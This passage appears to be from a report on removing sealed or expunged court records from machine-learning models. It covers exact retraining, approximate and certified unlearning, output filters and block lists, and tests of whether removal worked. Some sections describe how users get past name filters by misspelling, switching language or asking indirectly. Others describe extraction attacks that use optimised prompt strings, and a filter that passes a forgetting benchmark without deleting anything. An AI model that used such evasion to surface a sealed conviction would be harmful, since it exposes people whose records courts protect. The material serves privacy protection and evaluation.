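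Sharding also reduces accuracy, because each model trains on only part of the data. When Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on two simple tasks, predicting shoppers' purchases and reading house numbers in photographs. Retraining was 4.63 times as fast for 8 deletions on the first task and 2.45 times as fast for 18 on the second. On ImageNet, a much harder task of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, retraining was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the right answer was among the models' top five guesses 19.45 percentage points less often. ImageNet has about 1,280 pictures per category, so each of the 20 models trained on only around 64 of them.

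Court data often look more like ImageNet. If only three past defendants committed an unusual offence, at least 17 of the 20 models were trained without an example of it, and their votes will outnumber those of the models that had one. Starting from a model already trained on other data recovers much of the lost accuracy. In an image test with ten shards, this reduced the loss to about four percentage points for the top guess and less than one for the top five. A judgment predictor fine-tuned from a general language model would benefit similarly.

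### When the state seals records in bulk

Bourtoule and colleagues justified their method partly by estimating that people ask for about one record in a million to be removed. That may be right for people who petition one at a time, but it is far too low for automatic sealing. Suppose a model's training data cover a million people, including all 170,000 whose records Connecticut has cleared. With 20 shards, the developer would have to retrain every one. To retrain only half the shards, the developer would need about 245,000 of them, each with about four people, too few for a model to learn much from.

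Bulk sealing does make full retraining cheaper per person. Divided among 170,000 people, $190 million is about $1,100 each.

Automatic sealing is unusually predictable. In New York, a misdemeanour normally becomes eligible three years after the sentence, so a developer can estimate the date in advance. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the records most likely to be deleted, so that deletions affect only a few small shards. A developer could put every New York misdemeanour due for sealing in 2029 into one shard, then retrain or drop that shard that year. New convictions restart the waiting period, so some records would be sealed later than planned. A model trained only on minor convictions from a single year would also learn from a skewed sample of crime, and Bourtoule and colleagues warn that grouping people by how likely they are to ask for deletion may make predictions less fair.

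Achille and colleagues recommend a related trick: putting the risky records near the end of training and restarting from a checkpoint taken before the first of them. X calculates that if a training run goes through the data once and m deleted records are scattered at random through it, the developer must on average repeat about m/(m + 1) of the run, even with a perfectly placed checkpoint. The repeated share is 50% for one record, 95% for 20 and 99.5% for 203. In X, deleting 203 records that all came late in training required repeating only 41% of the run.

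All of this depends on knowing which records are risky. In *Ready2Unlearn*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort data into "revocable" and "stable" before training, so that later removal takes fewer steps, although it is only approximate. They leave the sorting to each organisation, but suggest that user data tend to be revocable and publicly accessible information tends to be stable. Public court records don't fit this pattern, because a court may close them after the developer has copied them.

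### Exact removal from language models

Sharding is awkward for a large language model because 20 shards require storing 20 models and running all of them for every answer. Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion but adds models to store and run. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, concludes that nobody has solved this trade-off. Recent work avoids it by isolating only part of the model.

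*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model trained on public data. Each data owner copies some of its layers and trains the copy, called a module, on a private collection, while the rest of the model stays frozen. A router then selects which owners' modules process each word. Deleting an owner's module removes that collection completely, without retraining. The full model had up to 37 billion weights and did 41% better than the public model on average across 31 tests.

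A developer could train a separate module on each state's court records and drop the module if the state withdrew its data. Dropping it over a single expungement would be drastic, because every other record in it would be lost too. The developer could instead retrain the module without the expunged record, but that costs more as the module grows. Either approach guarantees removal only from the private collections, so a conviction that a newspaper reported in the public data would remain.

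Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, work with much smaller pieces. They fine-tune a separate copy of a general model on each person's data, note how far each weight moved, and add all the movements together in one merged model. To remove a person, the developer repeats that person's fine-tuning, which gives the same movements again, and subtracts them:

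merged weights without person u = M₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T) − τ_u

Simple merging combines a general model's weights with the changes that each person's data caused, but the model becomes less accurate as the number of people grows. Earlier repairs relied on information shared among everyone's data, so deleting one person's data meant redoing the repair for everyone. Kuo and colleagues avoid this by randomly choosing, before any training, whether each weight may move only up or only down. With up to 2,500 merged models, each with 0.7 to 1.5 billion weights, removal took up to 250 times less computing than with other merging methods.

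The method suits a legal publisher that fine-tunes on many separate cases, but the subtraction only works if the developer still has the data to be removed and can repeat the training on the same hardware and software. A Texas background-check company that promptly destroyed its files after receiving notice of an expunction, as the statute requires, could no longer use the method to remove them from its model. It would have to run the subtraction before destroying the files.

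X's approach keeps the model whole and instead logs which records went into each training step, the random settings and the learning rate. To delete a record, the developer loads an earlier checkpoint and repeats the run from there, with a blank in place of the record. On models of up to 2.8 billion weights, this matched a separate run without the records bit for bit. Closing up the gaps instead of leaving blanks gave different weights every time, although the retained records were the same, so more than one model can count as "the model trained without the record".

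None of these methods works on a model trained in the ordinary way. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose data and training were not split up to allow removal.

### Batching, waiting and knowing what went in

Removing a record costs least when the developer is about to train a new model anyway. Leaving a thousand records out of a planned run costs about the same as leaving out one, and either costs little more than the search for the records. It therefore makes sense to batch removals for large models, and the main question is how long people should have to wait. A developer that replaces its main model twice a year could promise that a sealed conviction will be gone from it within about six months, plus training time. That misses the GDPR's deadline, but it is much better than a promise with no time limit. The promise also means little unless the developer retires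 the old model when the new one is released.

Developers should check their court records against the current public versions immediately before each training run. Otherwise the new model will be trained on any case sealed since the records were collected.

Developers could also wait before training on new records. Waiting does little harm to a risk score, because its training data must in any case come from defendants whose later conduct is already on file. It does more harm to a legal language model, since lawyers need last year's rulings, though the developer can supply these through retrieval. The delay would have to be long to catch most changes. Three years would cover a New York misdemeanour that the state sealed on schedule, but it would have missed both invented cases, because the bookkeeper's reversal came after four years and the shoplifter's expungement after nine. Holding back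 only the names for nine years would do much less damage than holding back all criminal cases, which would leave the model very out of date.

All of these policies require records of where the training data came from. When an expungement order arrives, the developer needs to know whether it holds the opinion, which archive the opinion came from, how many copies there are, and which models trained on it. These records take little space if the developer starts keeping them early. In X's tests, the log and the list of record identifiers took up 0.02% to 0.2% as much space as a single checkpoint.

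However, if the log identifies records by docket number, it still lists a sealed case after the developer deletes the text. X recommends replacing such identifiers with coded markers that only someone with a key can link to the record, and notes that redacting the training files leaves backups and other copies unchanged. A developer that wants to keep a sealed case out of every future collection has the same problem, because it needs some note of what to exclude.

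### Weights already released

Retraining does not change the copies of a model that other people have already downloaded, and those people can keep running the old weights without telling anyone. Dropping a module has the same limit, so an owner who withdraws a collection from a published FlexOlmo model removes it only from the copies that the owner or developer controls.

Publishing a version retrained without the record can even draw attention to that record. Someone with both versions could ask each about a list of names and look for people linked to an offence only in the old model's answers. Many differences would come from the randomness of training, but a conviction stated confidently in the old model's answers and absent from the new model's would stand out.

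A developer that plans to publish its weights should be stricter about court data than one that keeps its model on its own servers, and should decide before release which names to take out.

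## Unlearning methods that edit the trained model

When retraining would cost too much and the developer did not prepare for a cheaper exact method, the remaining option is approximate unlearning, in which engineers change the finished model's weights until it behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. For a simple risk score, a formula gives nearly the right weights, and engineers can put a limit on the error. No such formula exists for a language model, so engineers train the model away from the record and then test how much of it remains.

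### Subtracting one defendant from a risk score

The formula for risk scores uses an influence function, a statistical tool for estimating how much a single record affects a fitted model. The company starts with the trained weights, the record it wants to remove, and a table describing the curvature of the training error:

θ₋z ≈ θ + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here θ is the trained weights, z is the defendant's record, n is the number of records, and θ₋z is the weights that training without z would have produced. The model's error on z is ℓ(z, θ), and the gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ) lists how fast that error changes as each weight increases. The Hessian, H, is a table of how fast the gradient of the average training error changes as each weight increases. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, works like dividing by H.

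*Under the Influence* (2026) derives the formula from the fact that the gradients of all n records add up to zero when training ends, because no small change in the weights would reduce the total error. Without z, the remaining gradients add up to −∇ℓ(z, θ). Moving the weights by a small amount Δ changes this sum by about nHΔ, so the sum returns to zero when Δ = (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ).

Take the crude score based on 1,000 past defendants with a theft conviction, of whom 400 were rearrested. Written as a logistic regression with a single weight, it has θ = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.4055, which gives everyone in the group a 40% risk. A court then expunges the record of one of the 400. The gradient of his error is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and H is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24:

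θ₋z ≈ −0.4055 + (1/1,000) × (1/0.24) × (−0.6) = −0.4080

The new weight gives a risk of 39.94%, the same as a full refit.

The formula is less accurate for small groups, where one record matters most. For the unusual offence with only three past defendants, removing one of the two who were rearrested should lower the predicted risk from 66.7% to 50%, but the formula gives 54.8%, which leaves almost 30% of his effect in the score. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) measures the curvature on the remaining records only. That gives 48.6%, and repeating the calculation from the new weight gives 50.0%. A second step also helps in models with many inputs. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), increasing the number of inputs a hundredfold makes the error about 10 times smaller after one step and about 1,000 times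 smaller after two.

This works because the training error of logistic regression is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a step based on the curvature leads towards the bottom. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) explains that the method assumes a strictly convex error, which guarantees that H has an inverse. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), the predicted and actual effects of removing a training image matched closely for a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits.

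In a large neural network, however, many changes to the weights barely affect the error, so H has no usable inverse. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) adds a constant to H to make it invertible, but the answer then depends partly on the constant. According to *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024), critics have found that the estimates get worse as networks become deeper and wider. The direct calculation is also infeasible because H would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights.

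A company that still has its training files should usually just refit its risk score, which takes seconds. The formula is more useful to a company that wants to delete those files. For a score with ten weights, H is a table of 100 numbers that the company can calculate once and keep.

### Certified unlearning

Even a tiny weight left over after unlearning can reveal that a record was in the training data. Suppose a score has a separate weight for an offence that only one past defendant committed. With the usual penalty on large weights, retraining without him would set that weight to exactly zero. If an approximate method leaves it at 0.001, anyone who reads the weights can tell that the data once included someone with that offence. Guo and colleagues use a similar example to show that getting close to the retrained weights is not enough.

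Certified unlearning hides the leftover with random noise. An unlearning method M is (ε, δ)-certified if both of these hold for every set T of possible models:

P[M(A(D), D, z) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D \ z) ∈ T] + δ

P[A(D \ z) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · P[M(A(D), D, z) ∈ T] + δ

A is the training procedure, D is the training data, and D \ z is the data without the record. Under these conditions, editing and retraining are nearly equally likely to produce any particular model. ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the method is exact.

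For example, suppose an employer tests whether a model was ever trained on a man's record, and the test wrongly flags 5% of models retrained without it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the same test can flag at most about 5.5% of the edited models. The employer therefore learns almost nothing from a positive result.

Guo and colleagues add a random term to the error that the original training minimizes, so a company has to plan for removals before it builds the score. The bound on the error left after removals halves when the training set doubles, but it grows in proportion to the number of removals, so after enough expungements the company has to refit. Connecticut's 170,000 erasures would almost certainly exceed any reasonable limit. Ridge regression doesn't need the random term, because a single step gives the exact answer.

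A method from the University of California, Riverside, is meant for companies that no longer have their training data. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, start with the trained weights, the m records to remove, and a surrogate data set that resembles the original n records. They estimate the curvature of the retained data as:

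Ĥ = (n·Hₛ − m·Hᵤ) / (n − m)

Hₛ is the curvature measured on the surrogate data and Hᵤ the curvature measured on the records to remove. The company uses Ĥ to update the weights in one step, then adds random noise with a typical size of:

σ = (Δ/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

In this formula, Δ is an upper limit on the distance between the edited weights and the retrained ones. Δ grows as the surrogate data become less like the originals, which requires more noise. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise is about 4.8 times Δ.

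The method does not need the records the company keeps, but its calculation still uses the ones being removed. Danelski's statement, in the university's account of the work, that the method does not need access to the original training data is therefore only partly true. To use the method, a Texas company that destroyed a man's file when it received his expunction order would have to get the facts from him or the court again.

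The guarantee covers only classifiers whose training error is smooth and strongly convex, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. These include many risk scores and simple judgment predictors. The guarantee doesn't cover language models or ordinary neural networks, although engineers can replace a network with a linear approximation that it does cover. Danelski reports that Amit Roy-Chowdhury, one of the researchers, thinks the approach could eventually work for systems like ChatGPT.

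Even for simple models, the proof assumes that the company knows how far the surrogate data are from the originals. Without the originals, it can only estimate this distance from the model, and Basaran and colleagues accept that this weakens the guarantee. Accuracy held up well in their tests. After they removed 10% of a collection of dog photographs, the edited model identified the breed in 75.6% of new pictures, compared with 76.0% for a retrained model.

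Other researchers have certified neural networks by limiting the size of each training update and adding noise. Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, warn that accuracy can fall noticeably as such models get bigger. They propose training a base model on anonymised records and then fine-tuning it on the originals to recover accuracy. When someone asks for removal, the developer repeats the fine-tuning from the base model without their record. The new model contains only what the anonymised data revealed about that person.

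In one version of this method, the developer chooses a number k, and someone trying to match an anonymised record to a person has at most a 1/k chance of succeeding. With k = 10, the chance could be as high as one in ten, which a European regulator might not consider "insignificant" (the EDPB's test) when the record is a criminal conviction.

### Training a language model away from a record

For language models, most methods continue training with a new objective:

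total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model does worse on the forget set. The retain loss is the ordinary training error on text that the model should still handle well, and λ sets the weight of the retain loss.

Gradient ascent is the simplest of these methods. It reverses the normal training step, so each update makes the words of the forget set less likely. The error it increases, −log p, has no upper limit, so gradient ascent keeps changing the weights after the model has forgotten the record, even though the model uses those same weights for other text.

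Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as the text becomes less likely. The sigmoid formula in *SoK* can be rewritten as:

L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

π is the probability that the model now gives the text in the forget set, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a setting that the engineers choose. The result is a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r = π/π₀. This factor is 1 at the start and approaches zero as the model forgets.

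The table shows how strongly each method pushes down the raw score of the surname in case A. The calculations are for a single-token surname, a β of 1 and an original model that gave the name an assumed probability of 0.95.

| Current probability of the surname | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |

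A model that had never seen the case would give the surname a probability of about 0.0001, so unlearning should stop when the probability falls to that level. Gradient ascent pushes hardest at that point, while NPO has almost stopped.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that NPO made the model forget more than gradient ascent did for the same loss of other abilities on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. Increasing the weight on the retain loss at first improved both forgetting and general ability, but increasing it further reduced forgetting.

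If engineers put the whole opinion in case A into the forget set, they train the model to unlearn the opinion's point about intent at a self-service till as well as the name. *SoK* describes methods that pick out particular tokens, and these suit court opinions better because the harmful part is short.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it reads:

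L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

h is the activations of the model being edited at one chosen layer, and h₀ is the original model's activations there. x_f is text from the forget set and x_r is text from the retain set. u is a fixed random direction, c sets how strongly the method steers towards it, and α sets the weight of the second term. Training scrambles what the model calculates when it reads the forget text and keeps its calculations on the retain text the same. On a model with seven billion weights, RMU reduced the number of correct answers to questions about hazardous biology and cyberattacks, and largely preserved general knowledge.

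RMU suits a whole topic better than a single person. The shoplifter may share a surname with thousands of people, and the retain loss protects only the kinds of text the engineers thought to include. The edited model might therefore write nonsense about someone else with that surname.

Xu and colleagues also describe a more precise approach, which uses a second model to break the activations into recognisable features and then edits the weights connected with one of them. It affected unrelated knowledge less than the methods it was compared with, but it works only if a feature corresponds to the target. A private person who appears in a single opinion is unlikely to have such a feature.

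### Results on personal information

Parii, van Osch and Sun (2025), in *Machine Unlearning of Personally Identifiable Information in Large Language Models*, invented 225 people and wrote ten questions and answers about each, covering 16 kinds of personal data such as phone numbers, bank accounts and illnesses. They trained two Llama models to memorise the answers, then tried to remove some of them. Their method garbles the person's name in a question and trains the model to answer the real question more as it answers the garbled one.

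Llama 3.1 8B still gave the private answer to about 20% of the prompts when the method replaced each token of the name with a probability of 25%, and to less than 1% when it replaced every token. To limit the damage, the researchers also trained on nine similar items about other people for every item they removed. A developer removing the shoplifter's conviction this way might have to write nine fake convictions for invented people. Parii and colleagues note that passing their tests would not on its own show compliance with the GDPR.

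Results vary by type of data. According to Parii and colleagues, the method in Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Proactive Privacy Amnesia for Large Language Models*, completely stopped phone numbers from leaking, but reduced the exposure of addresses by between 9.8% and 87.6%. The method was tested only on emails.

*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 unlearning methods on about 500,000 emails that a US regulator had released from the energy company Enron, and on the birth dates and birthplaces of invented authors. Most methods changed mainly the last layers of the model and left the personal data largely intact in the earlier ones, so a little further training could bring it back. RMU held up better than methods that change the model's answers directly, but it did more damage to the model's other abilities.

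Chen and colleagues also found that unlearning one person's data made the model forget some other people's data. This effect was stronger when the two people's records had moved the weights in similar ways during training (a correlation of 0.73), and was almost unrelated to whether one had emailed the other (−0.04). If court records behave similarly, removing the shoplifter could weaken the model's memory of strangers' similarly worded convictions and leave a co-defendant's conviction untouched. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that unlearning private information differs fundamentally from unlearning general knowledge.

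A method can also forget too much. Xu and colleagues discuss a comparison in which gradient ascent with a retain loss suppressed the target strongly but scored badly on privacy, because the edited model behaved so unlike a retrained one. Suppose a retrained model would give the shoplifter's surname a probability of one in 10,000 and the edited model gives it one in a billion. Someone who can see those probabilities could guess that engineers had removed the name. When the comparison left out privacy, the method moved ahead of some other methods, so reporting only how much a model forgot can make a poor method look good.

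Courts will keep sealing records, so a model may need repeated edits, each starting from weights that earlier edits have changed. Xu and colleagues warn that later edits can restore information that earlier ones removed, and that damage to the model's other abilities can build up. They describe a method that keeps each removal in a small add-on to the model and uses a detector to determine when to switch it on. Across seven data sets, it preserved other abilities better than competing methods, but it needs more storage and more computing for each answer.

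A developer facing automatic sealing could instead collect a few months of orders, then go back to the original model and remove all the sealed records at once. This would stop the damage from building up, but the developer would have to keep every sealed record to remove them all again next time. Some methods need less data. *Less is More* (2026) avoids using the original training corpus, partly to keep from exposing private data a second time, and matched the best existing methods on TOFU.

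Nobody appears to have tested unlearning on court records. The 15 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues list cover material such as novels, news, invented authors and Wikipedia biographies, but not court judgments. One of them, *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), was a competition that drew over 100 submissions and included invented biographies with fake social security numbers. Parii and colleagues also used invented people, although they presented their work at a workshop on legal language processing.

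Results on invented profiles probably make the task look easier than it is for a court record. An invented phone number appears in a few question-and-answer pairs, and nothing else in the training data depends on it. The shoplifter's name appears in a dozen copies of an opinion, in later opinions that cite it and in news stories, next to legal reasoning that the model should keep. A proper test would check both that the model no longer links the name to the offence and that it can still explain the point about intent.

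### Filters, refusals and the list of blocked names

Many developers will prefer to leave the weights unchanged and control what users see. An output filter checks the model's draft answer, and an input filter checks the user's question. A developer can also add a hidden instruction to every conversation telling the model not to discuss certain people. Some developers instead train the model to refuse. This changes the weights, but *SoK* classes it as suppression because the aim is to change the model's behaviour, not to delete the information stored in it.

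The developer can switch on a filter the day an order arrives, and can set it to block the shoplifter's name only when it appears next to the offence, so the rest of the opinion stays available. But a user may get past the filter by misspelling the name, asking in another language, or asking who the defendant was in the self-service till case.

A filter that blocks the shoplifter's name must contain the name. As the developer adds a name for each expungement order, the file turns into a list of people with expunged records. The records were spread over many courthouses, but the list puts the names in one place, where an employee could copy them or a hacker could steal them. Bogen and colleagues point out that suppression may require an operator to keep the information it wants to hide. They compare this to Facebook's attempt to stop the spread of intimate images posted without consent, in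 which Facebook asked people to upload the images so that it could recognise them.

The law already allows some lists of people with expunged records, since North Carolina needs a note of a person's first expunction to enforce its bar on a second. But a state agency keeps that note under rules about who may see it, and no such rules cover an AI developer's block list.

Outsiders may be able to rebuild the list from the chatbot's answers. Suppose an employer asks about 1,000 job applicants, ten of whom are on the list. The chatbot answers "I can't discuss this person" for those ten and "I have no information about this person" for most of the others. The employer can probably infer that the ten have expunged records. If the developer also blocks 90 of the other applicants at random, a refusal means only a 10% chance of an expunged record, but that is still ten times the rate among all the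 applicants.

Giving the same answer for blocked people and unknown people mostly solves this. The list itself is harder to protect. A developer could store a scrambled code for each name, but anyone who obtained the file and knew the scrambling method could scramble the names on a voter roll the same way and look for matches. Adding a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Several research methods have the same weakness, because they store the records to be forgotten in a database or put them in the prompt so that the model can avoid them.

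A general chatbot can avoid keeping a list of names by declining to link any private individual to a criminal offence unless the user has supplied a document that does so. The shoplifter is then treated like everybody else, so a refusal doesn't reveal whether a record exists. However, the chatbot also refuses to tell people about convictions that are still public, and about the bookkeeper's reversal, which the bookkeeper wants known. It also has to decide who counts as a private individual. For an ordinary person with an expunged misdemeanour, this is probably the best protection available without retraining.

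### Whether suppression is enough

A. Feder Cooper, Bogen and colleagues argue that researchers confuse two different aims when they use "unlearning" for both removing the effect of training data on a model's weights and suppressing the model's output. A filter can hide a conviction that the weights still contain, and a model retrained without a document can still produce its contents.

Their clearest example of the second problem is an image generator whose developers trained it only on openly licensed pictures. It could still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the pictures included people's own photographs of the character. In case A, the later opinions that cite the shoplifter by name could have the same effect as those photographs. A user can also paste an old news story into the chatbot, and the model will discuss the conviction as if the unlearning had never happened.

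Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning alone is unlikely ever to give full legal compliance. But they do not think the law always requires removal. In their view, suppression is often what people care about, and it resembles what the EU's Court of Justice required of Google in a 2019 case. Google had to keep certain links out of its search results in the EU, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues expect judges and regulators to require reasonable efforts from developers rather than perfect results.

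Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues also think that data protection law requires less than removal, but for a different reason. Under the GDPR, anonymised data are no longer personal data, so a developer that truly anonymises a record need not delete it. This argument gives little support to filters, because the weights behind a filter may still link a name to an offence.

The comparison with Google is only partly convincing, because a search engine links to other people's pages, while a developer whose model has memorised a conviction holds the information itself. Suppression also doesn't help once the weights are public, and it probably falls short of the Texas duty to destroy expunged records.

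But for a chatbot that runs only on the developer's own servers, suppression gives the shoplifter most of the protection an expungement is meant to provide. A landlord who asks about the name learns nothing, and the protection starts within days instead of at the next training run. The CNIL suggests such measures where retraining would be disproportionate. The developer should still leave the record out of the next model. The developer can take the shoplifter's name off the block list once the old model is retired, if the new one shows no sign of the conviction.

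## Checking that a record has been removed

Suppose the developer tells the shoplifter in case A that the conviction is gone from its model. The shoplifter can ask the chatbot about it, but if the answer doesn't mention the conviction, the shoplifter can't tell whether the developer retrained the model, edited its weights or put the name on a block list. Other people can check more, depending on their access.

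### Who has to be convinced

The shoplifter mostly needs to know that a landlord won't learn of the conviction from the model. A court needs to know whether the developer obeyed an order or a statute, and in a civil claim the standard of proof is usually "more likely than not". A regulator cares more about whether the developer's procedure works for everyone who sends a request than about any one name.

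| Who | Usual access | Tests within reach |
|---|---|---|
| The person | The public chatbot | Direct questions, simple attempts at extraction |
| A court | Whatever it orders the developer to produce | Any, through an expert |
| A regulator | Internal tests and training records, sometimes the weights | Any, across many people's records |

A tester has black-box access if they can only enter text and read the model's output, and white-box access if they have its weights. If the developer has published the weights, everybody has white-box access.

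### Asking the model directly

The simplest test is to ask the system whether the shoplifter has a criminal record. If the answer gives the right offence, year and town, the system still links the person to the conviction. If it doesn't, the tester has learned only that the system did not give those details in response to this exact question.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed that a model can pass a test of forgetting without having forgotten anything. They used TOFU, the benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, and left the model's weights unchanged. They added a filter that refused to answer whenever the question or the draft answer contained the full name of an author on the forget list. In the two smaller versions of the benchmark, the filter refused every question it should have. In the largest, it refused 99.7% of them, missing one that gave only an author's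 surname. It let through every question it was not meant to refuse.

Most research has relied on scores like these. Of the 72 papers from 2024 that Thaker and colleagues surveyed, 82% used one set of questions about what the model should forget and a separate set about what it should keep. Real questions often mix the two. When the researchers asked about a forgotten author and a retained author in one prompt, a retrained model made up an answer about the first and got the second right. One edited model refused to answer either part. Another system, which tries to detect questions about forgotten authors, answered both parts correctly. A test for case A should therefore include a mixed question, such as a lawyer asking who the defendant was in the self-service till case and what the court decided about intent.

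A good test also checks whether the removal damaged the model's other abilities. Thaker and colleagues tested a model that had been edited with RMU to forget hazardous biology. They gave it ordinary multiple-choice questions, replacing one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2". The edited model's accuracy fell by 28%, while the original model's generally rose. A model edited to forget the shoplifter might similarly fail on any question that cites the case.

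Automatic scoring introduces its own errors. Many tests score an answer by how many words it shares, in order, with the correct one. Suppose the correct answer is "The defendant was convicted of shoplifting in 2017". The answer "Shoplifting, 2017" reveals the conviction but shares only two of the eight words, while "The defendant was acquitted of shoplifting in 2017" is wrong and shares seven. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe this flaw in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, and add that a model can reach the right option in a multiple-choice test by reasoning, without having memorised anything.

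### Trying to extract the record

A more determined tester can run the standard test for verbatim memory, which is to give the model part of the opinion and see whether it continues the text word for word. If it does, that is strong evidence that the model memorized the opinion, because a model is very unlikely to produce the next fifty words by chance.

Other extraction methods search by computer for a string of text that makes the model output the answer. These results are harder to interpret because the string itself can contain information about the answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows this for an attack that puts 100 specially chosen tokens in front of each question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, and writing down the answers that the attack got right would take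 about 1,430 bits.

To test their suspicion, Feng and colleagues deliberately trained a copy of a small model on the answers to a biology test and searched for a string that worked on that copy. They then put the string before the same questions and gave them to the original model, which had not been trained on the answers. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, so the string had apparently given the model information about the test. The name, offence and year in case A take up only a few dozen bits, which three or four well-chosen tokens could carry. A tester who searches for a string that makes the model say "shoplifting" may only be supplying the offence through the string.

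It is fairer to compare the length of the passage with that of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If the prompt is much shorter, the model must have supplied the rest. Feng and colleagues recommend requiring unlearned models to pass tests like this. If the test shows that a model still memorises the passage, the unlearning failed, but a test that finds nothing is inconclusive.

The result also depends on how researchers get the model's answer. The 100-token attack reached 53.9% accuracy when they took the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model gave the highest probability, but only 26.3%, about the same as guessing, when the model had to write out its answer. The second figure is more relevant to the shoplifter because a landlord will use a chatbot that writes answers. Someone who downloads the weights can use either method.

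### Membership inference

Membership inference estimates whether a given record was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures the model's error in predicting the record's text, which is the same error that training reduces. Models usually predict text they trained on better than similar text they have never seen, so the tester chooses a threshold and flags any document whose error is below it. To set the threshold, the tester needs documents that can't have been in the training data, such as opinions that courts published after the developer finished collecting data.

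Two rates describe how good the test is. The true positive rate is the share of documents in the training data that the test correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other documents that it flags by mistake. Suppose these are 30% and 5%. A judge has no idea whether a developer really removed an opinion and thinks both possibilities equally likely. In 1,000 disputes like this, the results would be:

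| | Developer did not remove it | Developer removed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the opinion | 150 | 25 | 175 |
| Test does not flag it | 350 | 475 | 825 |

If the test flags the opinion, the chance that it is still in the model rises from 50% to 86% (150 of 175). If the test doesn't flag it, the chance falls only to 42% (350 of 825). A negative result should therefore barely change the judge's belief, though the developer would naturally present it as proof of removal.

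If the test had a true positive rate of 80%, which is more plausible for an opinion that appears in the training data a dozen times, a negative result would reduce the chance that the record remains to 17%. The test is almost useless for a risk score, because it is nearly impossible to tell whether the model still reflects a defendant whose record moved one weight by 0.00013.

The same weak test works much better on a large group of records. A regulator testing 200 opinions that a developer says it removed should expect about 10 flags if the developer removed them all and about 60 if it removed none. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Membership inference is therefore more useful for checking a developer's procedure than for reassuring one person that their record is gone.

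A positive result can also be misleading, because a model retrained without the original opinion in the shoplifting case may still predict that opinion's text unusually well if later opinions quote it at length.

An edited model can also fail in the opposite direction, by assigning the removed text too low a probability. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) included a test for this in *MUSE*, one of the first broad benchmarks for unlearning in language models. They tested eight methods on models with seven billion weights, using BBC news stories and the Harry Potter books. They checked whether each edited model could still repeat the removed text or answer questions about it, whether its training on the text could still be detected, and whether it kept its other knowledge. Larger removals and several removals in a row did more damage to the models' other knowledge.

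These are some of the results for news. The first, second and fourth columns score, out of 100, how close the model's answers are to the original text or the correct answer. In the third column, zero is ideal. A large negative number there means that membership inference can still identify the removed text as training data, and a large positive number means that the model assigns the text a suspiciously low probability.

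| Model | Repeats removed text | Answers questions about it | Membership | Answers questions about retained news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the text | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO, kept close to the original on retained text | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

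A model treated with gradient ascent and a retain loss would pass a test based on questions, because its score of 31.0 is close to the retrained model's 33.1. But membership inference would show that someone had tampered with the model, and it lost half its knowledge of the news it was supposed to keep. Plain gradient ascent came closest to hiding the removal, but only because it had ruined the model. The retrained model's scores for the removed text are above zero, so zero is the wrong target for a developer.

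These models and methods are from 2024. Newer methods do better on some of the measures, but checking that a record has been removed still requires running several tests at once.

### Comparing with a retrained model

The most direct check is to train a second model without the record and see whether anyone can tell it from the model edited to remove the record. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, set this up as a game. The tester chooses the training data, receives the model trained on it, and then picks the records to remove. A referee produces one model by unlearning and another by retraining, and hands over both unlabelled. The unlearning method passes if the tester can do no better than guess which is which.

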